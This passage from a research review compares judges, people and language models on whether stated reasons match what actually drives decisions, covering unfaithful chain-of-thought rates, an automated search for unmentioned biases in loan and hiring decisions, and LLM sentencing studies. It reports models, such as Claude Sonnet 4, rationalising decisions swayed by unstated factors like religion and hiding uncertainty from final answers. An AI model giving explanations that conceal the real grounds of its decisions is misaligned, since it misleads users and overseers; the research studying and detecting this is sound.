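| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (before training as a chatbot) | 3.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
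| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, long reasoning | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short reasoning | 0.04% |

Reasoning models did well, though all of these models are now old. Some of the low rates of unfaithfulness are probably slight overestimates, because when the researchers collected many more responses from the eight most consistent models, only about 76% of the unfaithful pairs still counted as unfaithful.

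Claude 3.7 Sonnet contradicted itself slightly more often when it could reason at length. It often declined to answer for lack of information when its reasoning limit was short, but more often made up facts and answered anyway when the limit was long. In one example, it changed the release date of the more obscure of two Indian films between answers, and so said that each film came out after the other. It expressed uncertainty about that date in about a third of its chains of thought, but never in the final answers shown to the user.

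Swapping the names may change which facts a model retrieves, and those facts may then determine the answer, rather than the leaning coming first and the facts following. That can't explain the pairs in which the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed, but these were a minority (a median of 18% across the eight models with enough unfaithful pairs to compare). In Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers could also partly predict the leaning for a type of question from the model's internal activity before it began to reason. Their best predictor accounted for about two thirds of the variation, though they had tried many.

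This method works because exactly one answer in each pair is right. Opposite decisions on a loan or a criminal sentence can both be defensible, so researchers have to find bias there by changing the person and keeping the rest of the file the same.

### An automated search

Researchers usually choose which biases to test for, and may miss the ones they don't think of. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the choice. Their procedure has five steps:

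1. A language model reads 30 varied applications and proposes factors that might affect a decision, such as the applicant's religion or tone of writing. It doesn't see any decisions.
2. For each factor, a language model writes two versions of an application, one that adds or strengthens the factor and one that removes it. Another check throws out factors whose versions differ in other ways too.
3. The model under test decides the original applications. If its reasoning cites a factor as grounds in more than 30% of them, the procedure drops that factor.
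4. The model decides both versions of many applications. The procedure again drops any factor that the reasoning cites in more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.
5. A statistical test checks whether the changes go mostly one way.

Suppose a model decides 1,000 pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's religion. In 60 pairs it approves only the Hindu applicant, and in 20 only the Christian one. If religion made no difference, these 80 pairs should split about evenly. A split of 60 to 20 would arise by chance far less than once in 1,000 tries. The effect size is the difference in approval rates, 40 in 1,000 or 4 percentage points. Like the figures from the between-group experiments on judges, this is a net difference, so it gives only a minimum for the influence rate.

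Arcuschin and colleagues also require stronger evidence when they test more factors. With 100 factors, each needs a p-value below 0.0005 instead of the usual 0.05, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to about 5%.

In a test on a model with secret instructions to favour certain applicants, the procedure detected 85% of these biases. When the model was told to state its bias openly, the procedure correctly excluded every one. The language model that decides whether the reasoning cites a factor agreed with human readers 84% of the time. It more often mistakenly found a citation where the humans saw none than missed one they saw.

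### The biases it found

Seven models decided whether to interview job candidates, approve loans and admit students to university. The table lists the biases that the models mostly left out of their reasoning. Where the procedure tested a bias in several ways, the range covers all of them.

| Favoured applicants | Job interviews | Loans | University places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 models, 2.8 to 5.1 points | 5 models, 1.5 to 2.8 points | 3 models, 2.6 to 6.0 points |
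| Racial or ethnic minorities | 5 models, 2.7 to 5.1 points | 2 models, 2.0 to 6.0 points | 4 models, 2.6 to 5.8 points |
| Religious minorities | none found | 1 model, 3.7 points | none found |
| Fluent English speakers | none found | 3 models, 2.1 to 4.8 points | none found |
| Formal writers | none found | 2 models, 3.3 to 4.4 points | none found |
| Spanish speakers | 1 model, 4.0 points | none found | none found |

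Every gender bias favoured women, and every racial or ethnic bias favoured minorities. Developers may have overcorrected when they trained the models not to discriminate, but Arcuschin and colleagues did not test this. They note that about a third of the biases have a 95% interval that includes zero, so some of the smaller ones may not be real.

Claude Sonnet 4 showed the religious bias. It approved one loan application and rejected another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Debt was the same share of income in both, but the model called it an insurmountable concern in its reasoning for the rejection and decided that good credit outweighed it in its reasoning for the approval. It didn't mention religion in either case. This is much like the hungry parole judge who holds the same record to a higher standard, except that here the researchers could read both decisions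 on otherwise identical applications.

Across 2,500 applications, Claude approved minority applicants 3.7 percentage points more often and cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. If it cited religion equally often in the decisions that religion actually swayed, the effect of religion that it left unstated is at least 3.2 points.

The 30% cut-off can discard biases as serious as those it keeps. In a further test on job applications, fluent English raised the interview rate by 21.5 points, but the procedure dropped it because 79% of the responses cited it. If the other 21% of the decisions it swayed didn't mention it, its hidden influence was about 4.5 points, more than that of most biases in the table. An employer may have good reason to want fluent English, but the procedure would also drop a racial or religious bias with the same figures.

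Grok 4.1 Fast had the fewest unmentioned biases, partly because it mentioned race and background so openly. On university applications, it mentioned one race-related factor in its reasoning 67.5% of the time, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, and it sometimes counted an applicant's likely ethnicity in her favour. The procedure drops factors mentioned this often before testing them, so nobody measured how much this one affected Grok's decisions. On loans, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. The procedure can count such a remark as citing the background, but if the background did affect the decision, the remark is a false denial.

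Small net effects can also conceal larger effects on individual applicants. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' responses to the same scenarios with and without information about race and gender. It ignored the direction of each change, so opposite changes did not cancel out. The average change was 1.34 logits for Qwen2.5-7B and 3.85 for GPT-4.1, though these figures don't measure whether the models disclosed the influence. Logits measure the odds of an answer on a logarithmic scale. A change of 3.85 would raise a probability of 50% to about 98%, but it would also lower one of 99.9% to about 95%, which would rarely alter a decision.

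### A reasoning model and its ordinary sibling

Chua and Evans found that reasoning models disclosed planted cues far more often than ordinary ones. Arcuschin and colleagues checked whether this also holds for biases nobody planted. They compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chatbot built from the same base model. Both decided the loan applications.

Each model had three biases that it did not mention in its reasoning. In both models, two of the three favoured ethnic minorities. The third favoured women in the reasoning model and formal writing in the chatbot. The procedure dropped about 97% of the factors that significantly affected each model's decisions, because the model mentioned them in its reasoning.

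Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that a preference from training may be harder for a model to put into words than an explicit cue. If so, the high disclosure rates for planted cues are a poor guide to how often a model would disclose that it favoured a defendant.

The evidence for this is thin, however. It comes from one pair of models and one task. The 97% is a share of factors, not of swayed decisions, and many of those factors are probably ordinary grounds for a loan that any model would cite. The three remaining biases had low disclosure rates in both models, but the procedure had selected them for their low rates. A better test would choose the biases in advance, regardless of whether the models' reasoning mentioned them, and compare the two models' disclosure rates on the decisions each bias swayed.

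### Sentencing in Chinese criminal cases

Interviews and loans resemble legal decisions only loosely. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) had 16 models sentence defendants in cases drawn from 1,100 Chinese court documents. The researchers produced 177,100 versions of the facts by varying 65 factors, including the defendant's sex, wealth and ethnicity, the judge's age, and whether the trial was broadcast online. They excluded cases where the law makes a factor relevant, as with the defendant's occupation in a bribery case.

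The prompt required each model to act as a judge and give only the sentence it would impose, without explanation. The models stated no grounds to compare with their sentences, so the study measures only what influenced those sentences.

Changing a factor changed the sentence in more than 15% of documents on average, even with randomness set to its minimum. This rate doesn't measure only the factor's influence, because models can give different answers to identical prompts even at that setting. It can also include slight changes in the number of months, where a yes-or-no decision would stay the same.

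To separate bias from random variation, Hu and colleagues compared each case with altered versions of it and checked whether a factor consistently raised or lowered sentences. They tested 96 such differences for each model. In 14 of the 15 models in the main analysis, more differences were statistically significant than chance could plausibly explain.

The defendant's wealth affected sentences in 10 of 13 models, while the victim's age did so in only one. The level of the court was among the factors that affected the most models. Higher courts usually try more serious crimes, so a model may have learned to associate those courts with longer sentences, even when the facts are the same.

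Where sex affected the sentence, models generally gave women shorter ones. Where household registration did, they tended to give people registered in the countryside longer ones. Earlier research had found both patterns in real courts. Models favoured minorities in the loan and admissions results, but the longer sentences for rural people show that they don't always favour disadvantaged groups. More accurate models also tended to show more bias, perhaps because models that learn how courts sentence also learn the courts' prejudices.

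The models' sentences differed from the real ones by an average of about 65 months, so none of this suggests that they were good at sentencing. Most of the models were small or medium-sized and had no reasoning training, although the one DeepSeek reasoning model in the study was not clearly fairer.

### Victims, doctors and prestigious employers

Sierra Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested five models for two biases known from research on people. One is the tendency to think better of someone's character because they have been a victim. The other is the halo effect, in which prestige or another attractive quality affects unrelated judgments. Liu gave the models short stories that differed in one detail and averaged ten valid answers to each version of a story. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and two versions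 of ChatGPT 5, one of which reasons at length before it answers.

The results are ratings, damages and prison terms, so they also measure how much a bias influenced the decisions, not whether the model disclosed it. The figures for people come from earlier studies that used different materials.

| What changed in the story | Effect on people | Effect on models |
|---|---|---|
| A classmate breaks a student's iPad instead of returning it | Student's character rated 0.5 points higher out of 9 | 0.5 to 1.9 points higher |
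| An assault victim had first consented to intimacy | Victim's character rated 0.9 points lower out of 9 | No difference in the two models that rated both versions |
| The employer sued for discrimination is prestigious | Pays 3 times as much | Pays 1.6 to 3.1 times as much |
| The person who stole from patients is a doctor, not a receptionist | 8 months longer in prison | From 3 months shorter to 13 months longer |
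| The expert witness on the defendant's mental state is from Ohio State, not Yale | Death sentence rated 1.5 points more likely out of 10 | 0.1 to 0.6 points more likely |

The models favoured victims at least as much as people did, and were mostly less influenced by prestige. Liu sees modest improvements over people in these results, but considers the models too inconsistent for courts to use at present. In the discrimination case, Gemini's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million, so one extreme answer can greatly change an average of ten. Some models also refused to answer, and Claude gave no usable answer about the doctor or the expert witness.

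Also, not every difference is clearly a bias. A prestigious company may pay higher salaries, so an employee who loses a job there may lose more money. The doctor may have abused a position of greater trust than the receptionist did, which a court could properly consider.

The finding about prior consent is weaker than it looks, because both versions of ChatGPT gave the victim the maximum 9 out of 9 whether or not she had first consented. The scale may have been too short to show a small difference in how they rated her in the two cases.

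## The same case put to judges, law students and language models

Sierra Liu's figures for people came from earlier studies with different stories, so some of the differences she found may be due to the stories. Other researchers avoided that problem by giving a model a case that judges had already decided.

### The war crimes appeal with GPT-4o as judge

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the war crimes appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o, varying the defendant's likeability and the precedent as in the original experiment with US federal judges. GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on the precedent and not on the defendant's likeability, the reverse of the judges' pattern.

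A news report, Tech.co's *Study*, says that GPT-4o followed the law in over 90% of cases, and that law students who had decided the same appeal followed precedent 85% of the time. The American judges' decisions agreed with the precedent they received in 16 of 32 cases, or 50%. Somebody who upheld every conviction, or tossed a coin, would also agree with the precedent about half the time. It is therefore easier to compare these figures after converting them into effects. If half the deciders receive each precedent, then:

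effect of the precedent = 2 × agreement rate − 100%

An agreement rate of 90% means that the precedent against the defendant raised the share of convictions upheld by 80 percentage points. A rate of 85% means a rise of 70 points, and the judges' rate of 50% means that the precedent had no effect.

Tech.co also reports that a sympathetic defendant swayed the judges 65% of the time, but the experiment can't have shown this, since each judge saw only one defendant.

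Norton and Rapoport (2025), a bankruptcy judge and a law professor, write in *I'll Be the Judge of That!* that the judges and GPT-4o worked from the facts, the briefs, and summaries of the lower court's opinion and the statute. Posner and Saran call the conditions nearly identical, but the judges had limited time and chose what to read, while a model processes everything in its prompt. Some judges may not have read the precedent closely enough for it to influence them.

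Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. According to their summary of the study, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in another prompt explicitly told it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o still followed the precedent, and even when it acknowledged the facts in the defendant's favour, it dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The first version of the paper reported "little success" with these prompts, and the current version reports none.

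The summary, which the language model Claude drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited, concludes that formalism is deeply embedded in the tested model's architecture. A few failed prompts can't establish that, because the tendency could equally come from training, and a different prompt might have worked.

### Ninety-one law students

In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024), Spamann and Klöhn compared 91 students from elite US law schools with 31 federal judges, one fewer than in their original analysis. The precedent affected the students' decisions, but the defendant's likeability did not. The students did the same experiment as the judges, so a shortage of time alone can't explain why precedent had no detectable effect on the judges.

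The students also differed from the judges in which documents they looked at and what reasons they wrote. Both differences were too large to attribute to chance, so the two groups seem to have approached the case differently from the start. *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* reports that most experiments on specifically legal tasks find that lay people behave very differently from expert judges.

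Posner and Saran argue from the students' results that GPT-4o is a worse judge than the professionals. Norton and Rapoport quote them as saying that GPT-4o performed nearly the same as the students, and that few people think students make better judges. Posner and Saran see the judges' apparent weakness as a strength, because a judge can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome.

This argument is hard to apply to the defendant's likeability. Horvat and Vuković had done the same things, so a judge who thought the rule too harsh should have departed from it for both.

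The argument is stronger for the precedent. Most of the American judges who mentioned the precedent favoring the defendant declined to follow it, usually because they read its key phrase as a passing remark. A student or a model that follows such a remark may be missing a distinction that an experienced lawyer would draw, so following the precedent more often does not clearly mean following the law better.

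The contrast over sympathy also depends on only 31 judges, and the defendant had much less effect in the larger international sample. GPT-4o may therefore differ less from judges in general than it did from that group.

### Kansas law or Nebraska law

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) uses the car accident case from Klerman and Spamann (2024), which 61 US federal judges had already decided. The participant plays a judge in Wyoming or South Dakota and must decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applies to a claim over an accident in one of those two states. Lawyers call this a choice-of-law question.

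Wyoming and South Dakota answer it differently:

- Wyoming has a fixed rule, which is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. If the cars collided in Kansas, Kansas law applies.
- South Dakota has a looser standard, which is to apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. The judge considers where the injury and the careless conduct occurred, where the parties live, and where any relationship between them is centred. These can point to different states.

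Klerman and Spamann also varied which side attracted sympathy. Three factors with two settings each make eight versions of the case, so only seven or eight judges decided each version.

GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Because there were only two possible answers, random guessing would have done almost as well as the judges. If the groups were of equal size, 52% means that judges were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose a result when the law favored it than when it didn't, give or take 25 points. Klerman and Spamann likewise found at best weak evidence that the law mattered.

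They found no evidence that sympathy mattered either. In both experiments, the law influenced the models more than the judges, but only the war crimes appeal suggests that sympathy influenced the judges more.

The judges followed the law somewhat more often under Wyoming's rule than under South Dakota's standard, though the difference could be due to chance. Posner and Saran count every departure from the law as an error, but accept that a judge applying a standard may be using the discretion it gives her. That discretion can't excuse a departure from Wyoming's rule. According to the University of Chicago Law School's report of his 2026 lecture, Posner attributed some of the judges' answers to plain factual or legal mistakes.

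Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, but some other models did. So not all language models are formalist, although Posner and Saran think that newer ones are moving towards formalism.

A perfect score on this task is less impressive than it sounds, because all eight versions concern the same accident. Running a model on them many more times would give a more precise result for that accident but would not show how the model handles other cases. The judges were also at a disadvantage, because in their own courts a law clerk would often research a technical question like this for them.

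### When the law and fairness conflict

In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) used six short cases in which applying the legal rule conflicts with what seems fair in the circumstances. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and with legal professionals, including judges. The six experiments comprised about 50,000 decisions.

The people balanced law and justice, but the models largely ignored justice when prompted to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when prompted to decide according to justice. Asking the models to consider sympathy for a party, or to predict what judges would decide, made them somewhat less formalist, but they remained far more rigid than people.

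These results make it unlikely that formalism is built into the models' architecture. Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to consider sympathy but still had it decide a legal appeal, and its decisions hardly changed. When Katz and Zamir told the models to use a different standard, the models applied it as strictly as they had applied the law. The models may therefore follow the law largely because the prompt tells them to.

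Fairness, unlike a defendant's likeability, is sometimes a proper ground for a decision. Norton says bankruptcy judges have a limited ability to "do equity", or adjust a result to make it fair. Where the law gives a judge that power, a model that doesn't consider fairness fails to apply part of the law.

Having to give reasons changed people's decisions but had little effect on the models'. A model that already applies the rule almost every time can't follow it much more closely, but some of the Chinese judges in Liu's experiments could. Adding precedents also made little difference to the models, although precedent had strongly affected GPT-4o in the war crimes appeal. The short cases may already have contained a clear rule, while the outcome of the appeal depended on the precedent.

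The models' decisions also varied much less than people's did. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* found the same when GPT, Gemini and Claude sentenced defendants in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, that 123 retired judges had also decided. Less variation is to be expected, because running one model repeatedly is closer to asking one judge to decide the same case many times than to asking 123 different judges.

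Consistency also has a drawback, because a harsh model that handled every case would affect every defendant, while one harsh judge among 123 affects only those who come before her.

### A disclosure rate with nothing to count

Sympathy had no detectable effect on GPT-4o, so the model may have had no influence to disclose. If sympathy swayed no decisions, the disclosure rate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so it would be wrong to score the model at either 100% for candour or 0% for concealment.

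Hidden influence is still defined here, and it is zero. A table that ranked models by disclosure rate alone would have to omit this model, even though zero is the best possible score for hidden influence.

Sympathy may still have swayed some of GPT-4o's decisions, because changes for and against the likeable defendant would cancel out in the averages. That can't have happened with GPT-5 in the accident case, because it gave the correct answer whichever party was sympathetic. Its influence rate for sympathy was therefore zero in that experiment, and none of the opinions it wrote there could have concealed a decision swayed by sympathy.

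This applies only to sympathy. A model can be unaffected by one factor and still omit the influence of another from its explanation, as Claude Sonnet 4 mostly did with religion on loan applications. To measure disclosure in the war crimes appeal, researchers would first have to find a factor that affects the model's decision in that case.

### What the models wrote

Nobody seems to have coded a model's opinions in the war crimes appeal the way Spamann and Klöhn coded the judges' reasons. Posner and Saran describe GPT-4o's reasons, but their description doesn't give the share of opinions that mention the defendant.

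Katz and Zamir come closest to comparing stated and actual grounds, because they examined the models' reasoning as well as their decisions. They found that models instructed to follow the law largely ignored justice in both, so in this respect the stated and actual grounds matched.

GPT-4o's reasons in the war crimes appeal appear to match its decisions too. Posner and Saran say it dismissed sympathy as legally irrelevant, and sympathy had no apparent effect on its decisions. A judge who said the same thing, but whose decision depended on the defendant's likeability, would be falsely denying that sympathy mattered.

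Some judges also mention things that don't decide a case. In *Snell*, an insurance dispute, the federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom wrote that he had asked an AI model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping. He found the answer helpful, but a different issue decided the case. Courts and researchers therefore can't assume that every factor a judge or model mentions influenced the decision.

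A proper comparison would give a model both versions of the appeal and have people code its opinions by the method used on the judges' reasons. The coders would need to distinguish opinions that recite the defendant's remorse from those that rely on it. Even if sympathy doesn't sway the model, the study could measure how often it mentions a precedent that changed its decision, since the Chinese judges often left such precedents out of their reasons.

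### Why the models are so formalist

Perhaps the models follow the law better than judges do. The accident case supports this, at least under Wyoming's rule, where the correct answer is hard to dispute. The war crimes appeal supports it less strongly, because a careful lawyer could decline to follow either precedent.

Models also do worse when the answer depends on what an ordinary word means. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) tested whether models can judge how an ordinary English speaker would apply a legal text to a set of facts, which is close to what Judge Newsom asked about the trampoline. Changing only the format of the question could lead a model to a very different conclusion. If the model were simply better at law, its answer should not depend so much on how the question is asked. The models' answers also correlated only weakly to moderately with people's judgments.

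Models are not formalist when they have to decide what happened. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* reports an experiment in which GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as jurors in sexual assault cases. They were more consistent than human jurors and less likely to convict, but showed the same psychological biases. The war crimes appeal had no disputed facts, so there was less room for bias in assessing the evidence.

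Posner offers a different explanation, which is that models learn the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions, without access to the motives and institutional pressures behind real decisions. If so, a model may decide on the grounds that judges state, even where the judges actually decided on others. The gap between stated and actual grounds would then be smaller for the model than for the judges whose opinions it learned from.

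This explanation also accounts for GPT-4o's failure to predict the judges' decisions. Judges seldom admit in published opinions that sympathy mattered, so a model that learned mainly from those opinions would also predict that judges are formalists. But training on court documents doesn't guarantee formalism, because opinions also record the facts and outcomes of cases, and a model can learn from patterns in those. The models that Hu and colleagues tested, for example, reproduced some of the biases that earlier research had found in Chinese courts.

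Posner doubts that the legal arguments a model writes motivate its decisions. A model could learn to write formal opinions without learning to decide cases formally. The experiments on sympathy show that a model's decisions can also be formal, but they don't show that its written arguments produced those decisions.

The models may also recognise the test, but simple recall doesn't fit the results. Spamann and Klöhn published their results in 2016, and the appeal closely follows a real case, so GPT-4o's training data may include both. The real tribunal ruled for the defendant, and a model repeating that ruling would have ruled for him whichever precedent it received. If GPT-4o had recognised the case and recalled the experiment's findings, it should have reproduced the judges' pattern when the prompt asked it to predict a panel of judges.

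GPT-4o may also have recognised the appeal as a kind of exam question and given the answer a law professor would reward, a possibility that is harder to exclude. The students may have done the same, which would help explain why their decisions were so similar to GPT-4o's. Asking a model whether it recognises the case would not settle the matter, because models can't reliably report what was in their training data. Researchers could test this by writing a new case with an unfamiliar legal question, keeping it offline until judges and models had decided it, and presenting it to the models as ordinary court work.

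## Asking people and models which factors they weighed

Language models may be better at reporting what they weigh in a decision than what was in their training data. Researchers can test how accurately people and models report what they weigh without planting a cue. They give the person or model many cases that differ in several known ways, work out from the decisions how much each factor counted, and then ask the person or model how much each one counted. The closer the two sets of figures are, the more accurate the report.

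Comparing stated and actual weights tests how a decider describes her general policy when asked directly. This differs from a disclosure rate, which measures what she mentions unprompted about particular decisions. A judge who never mentions a defendant's likeability in her opinions might still admit on a questionnaire that it has some influence on her decisions.

### Estimated weights and reported weights

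Suppose a judge decides several hundred invented bail applications. Each file rates three things from 0 to 1: how serious the charge is, how long the defendant's criminal record is, and how unlikeable he is. Only the first two are proper grounds. A regression, which is a statistical method for finding the weights that best reproduce a set of decisions, gives this formula:

case against bail = 0.8 × seriousness + 0.6 × record + 0.3 × unlikeability

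The higher the total, the more likely she is to refuse bail. Moving from the most likeable defendant to the least likeable adds 0.3, as much as moving halfway up the scale for criminal record. If she had to choose between two options instead, the regression would use the differences between them.

The researcher then asks the judge to weight the three factors herself, and calculates the correlation between her weights and the estimated ones. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means that they are unrelated. With e for an estimated weight, s for a stated one, and a bar for an average:

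r = Σ(e − ē)(s − s̄) ÷ √(Σ(e − ē)² × Σ(s − s̄)²)

The table shows two invented judges, Adams and Brown, who decide alike but describe their decisions differently.

| Factor | Estimated weight for both | Adams reports | Brown reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriousness of the charge | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Criminal record | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Unlikeability | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Correlation with the estimated weights | | 0.99 | 0.68 |

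For Brown, the top of the fraction is 0.087 and the bottom is 0.127, which gives 0.68. Brown admits exactly how much likeability matters but scores lower for confusing the two proper factors. Adams denies that likeability matters and still scores 0.99, because likeability was the least important factor. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that a decider has admitted an extralegal influence. Checking that requires comparing the stated and actual weights for each factor.

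### People choosing homes and films

Psychologists have long doubted that people can accurately report how much weight they gave each factor in a decision. Nisbett and Wilson argued in an influential 1977 paper that people are largely unaware of the factors and mental processes behind most of their choices, and that their explanations are mostly inferences they make afterwards. Frank had earlier made much the same claim about judges.

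Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, argue that research from the 1970s and 1980s probably misjudged how much people know about how they make choices. It assumed that everybody weighs all the factors and adds them up, but people often take shortcuts. Someone who chooses homes only by size may say so truthfully, but a researcher who fitted the wrong kind of formula could mark her answer as mistaken. The early studies also mostly tested small groups of undergraduates, whose choices had no consequences.

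Morris and colleagues therefore allowed for shortcuts. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. A table listed nine attributes of each option, such as size and nearby traffic for homes, or plot and dialogue for films. The homes were hypothetical, but the films were real, and participants later had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not tell them they would have to describe it.

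The researchers then fitted several formulas to each person's choices. One was the full weighted sum, and the others used one or more of three shortcuts:

- relying on a single attribute
- giving equal weight to every attribute that counts at all
- noting only which option is better on each attribute, and not by how much

The full weighted sum best described only 40% of participants. Afterwards, the participants reported how much each attribute had mattered and whether they had used each shortcut.

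| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation between estimated and reported weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, leaving out people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Identified their whole method correctly (17% by chance) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, and most of them could name it. But these easy cases don't account for the result. For each person's three most important attributes, the average correlations were still 0.71, 0.80 and 0.42 (third row).

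These figures surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the first two experiments to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. The scientists' average prediction was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more.

People could report their weights accurately without observing their own decision-making. For example, a participant might notice that she kept picking large homes and infer that size mattered to her. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to somebody else and paid these observers for accurate guesses about the weights. The observers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes, 0.17 lower than the deciders' own, and about 0.32 for films, 0.25 lower. Including the two groups of observers, the five studies involved 1,144 people, from samples that matched the US population in age, race and gender.

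The deciders clearly knew something that wasn't evident from their choices alone, but they may not have learned it through introspection. Someone may know from past experience, for example, that she hates small homes. Morris and colleagues doubt that past experience is the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films did not report their weights more accurately. They accept that their data can't rule it out.

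The experiments also made the task easier for participants than it would be for a judge. A table listed every factor, and nobody had a reason to conceal any of them. In court, no table lists the defendant's manner, and the case file doesn't record the time since the judge's last meal. Morris and colleagues suggest that where social biases are involved, people may prefer not to know what influenced them, or may know but not want to admit it.

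Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted it, including people's own ratings of how well they understand themselves. A judge's confidence that she knows the reasons for her decisions may therefore be poor evidence that she does.

### Models with preferences that researchers chose

Researchers can only estimate the true weights a person uses, but they can train a language model to use weights they have chosen. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues did this in *Self-Interpretability* (2025) with GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024. One of the researchers, Adam Morris, also led the study of homes and films.

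The researchers invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom made one type of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. They drew each attribute's weight at random from −100 to +100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They trained the models on 50 examples of each character's choices, which showed the two options and the one the character picked. The training material never included the weights.

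To check what the models had learned, Plunkett and colleagues had them make 50 new choices for each character and estimated the weights by regression. The estimated weights correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making such a choice and to report only how heavily they were weighting each attribute. These conversations didn't include the earlier choices, so the models couldn't infer the weights from them.

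The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. When the researchers put the same questions to the original models, which had not learned the characters' preferences, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. General knowledge of what people look for in a flat therefore can't explain the trained models' accuracy.

Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models to report weights by showing them the correct weights for half of the characters, then tested them on the other half. They also tested the models on 100 new characters for whom they had instilled no preferences, so the models had to rely on their own ideas of, for example, which breakfast cereal Jean Valjean would choose.

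| Preferences that the model reported | GPT-4o, before and after training in self-report | GPT-4o-mini, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Instilled by the researchers | 0.54, then 0.74 | 0.50, then 0.75 |
| The model's own | 0.46, then 0.71 | 0.40, then 0.70 |

The improvement on the models' own preferences matters most in practice, because developers and users usually want to know about preferences that nobody chose. But those results are easier to explain without self-knowledge. A model's choice of cereal for Jean Valjean depends on its general ideas about him, and it could use the same ideas to guess how much weight it gave each factor. Training in self-report may have taught it to turn such guesses into numbers more accurately.

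A correlation of 0.75 also doesn't show that the models knew the exact size of each weight. If weights are spread evenly between −100 and +100, a model would score about 0.87 by correctly reporting whether each attribute counted for or against an option and giving them all the same strength.

Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the models were introspecting, and they take no position on it. Training a model to choose low ceilings for Macbeth may also have made it more likely to write that Macbeth dislikes high ones, without the model examining how it decides. This may not matter to somebody who only wants an accurate account of a decision, but it would matter to a developer who wanted to rely on the same model's reports about some other kind of decision, because there would be less reason to expect those reports to be accurate too.

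In both the human and the model experiments, the decider chose many times between two options that differed in a few listed attributes. The researchers estimated the weight of each attribute from these choices, and the decider then assigned weights to the same attributes. Neither experiment included a factor that the decider was supposed to ignore. The main difference is that people had just made 100 choices and could remember some of them, while the models had no access to theirs.

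Plunkett and colleagues compare their trained models' correlations with the figure of about 0.80 for people choosing homes. The comparison is only rough, because the human figure is an average of each person's correlation, while the model's is a single correlation across all its weights for 100 characters. The people also had no training in self-report.

These results don't contradict the low disclosure rates in experiments with planted cues, because Plunkett and colleagues asked about each factor by name. A model might be able to report a factor accurately when asked and still leave it out of its chain of thought.

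### English magistrates and the rule with one factor

Magistrates decide the vast majority of criminal cases in England and Wales. Most magistrates are part-time lay people, and a few are paid lawyers. When they adjourn a case, they must decide whether to release the defendant, with or without conditions, or keep him in custody. *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way* (Dhami, 2001) estimated what these decisions depended on and compared the results with what the magistrates said they depended on.

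In the first of three studies, 81 magistrates from 44 courts decided 41 invented cases by post. The cases varied in nine factors:

- the defendant's sex, race and age
- the seriousness of the offence
- his previous convictions and bail record
- the strength of the prosecution's case
- his ties to the community
- what the prosecution asked for
- what the police had decided about bail

Dhami combined the factors so that no two tended to occur together. In real cases, for example, men may face more serious charges than women, which makes it hard to tell whether a court is reacting to the charge or to the defendant's sex.

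Dhami then fitted a simple rule to each magistrate's decisions. The rule checks the factors in order, up to a set number. If it finds one that points towards severity, it stops and predicts conditions or custody. If it finds none, it predicts unconditional release. For 61 of the 81 magistrates, the best version of the rule checked only one factor. For one of these magistrates, the rule predicted conditions or custody whenever the offence was a more serious one, and unconditional release otherwise.

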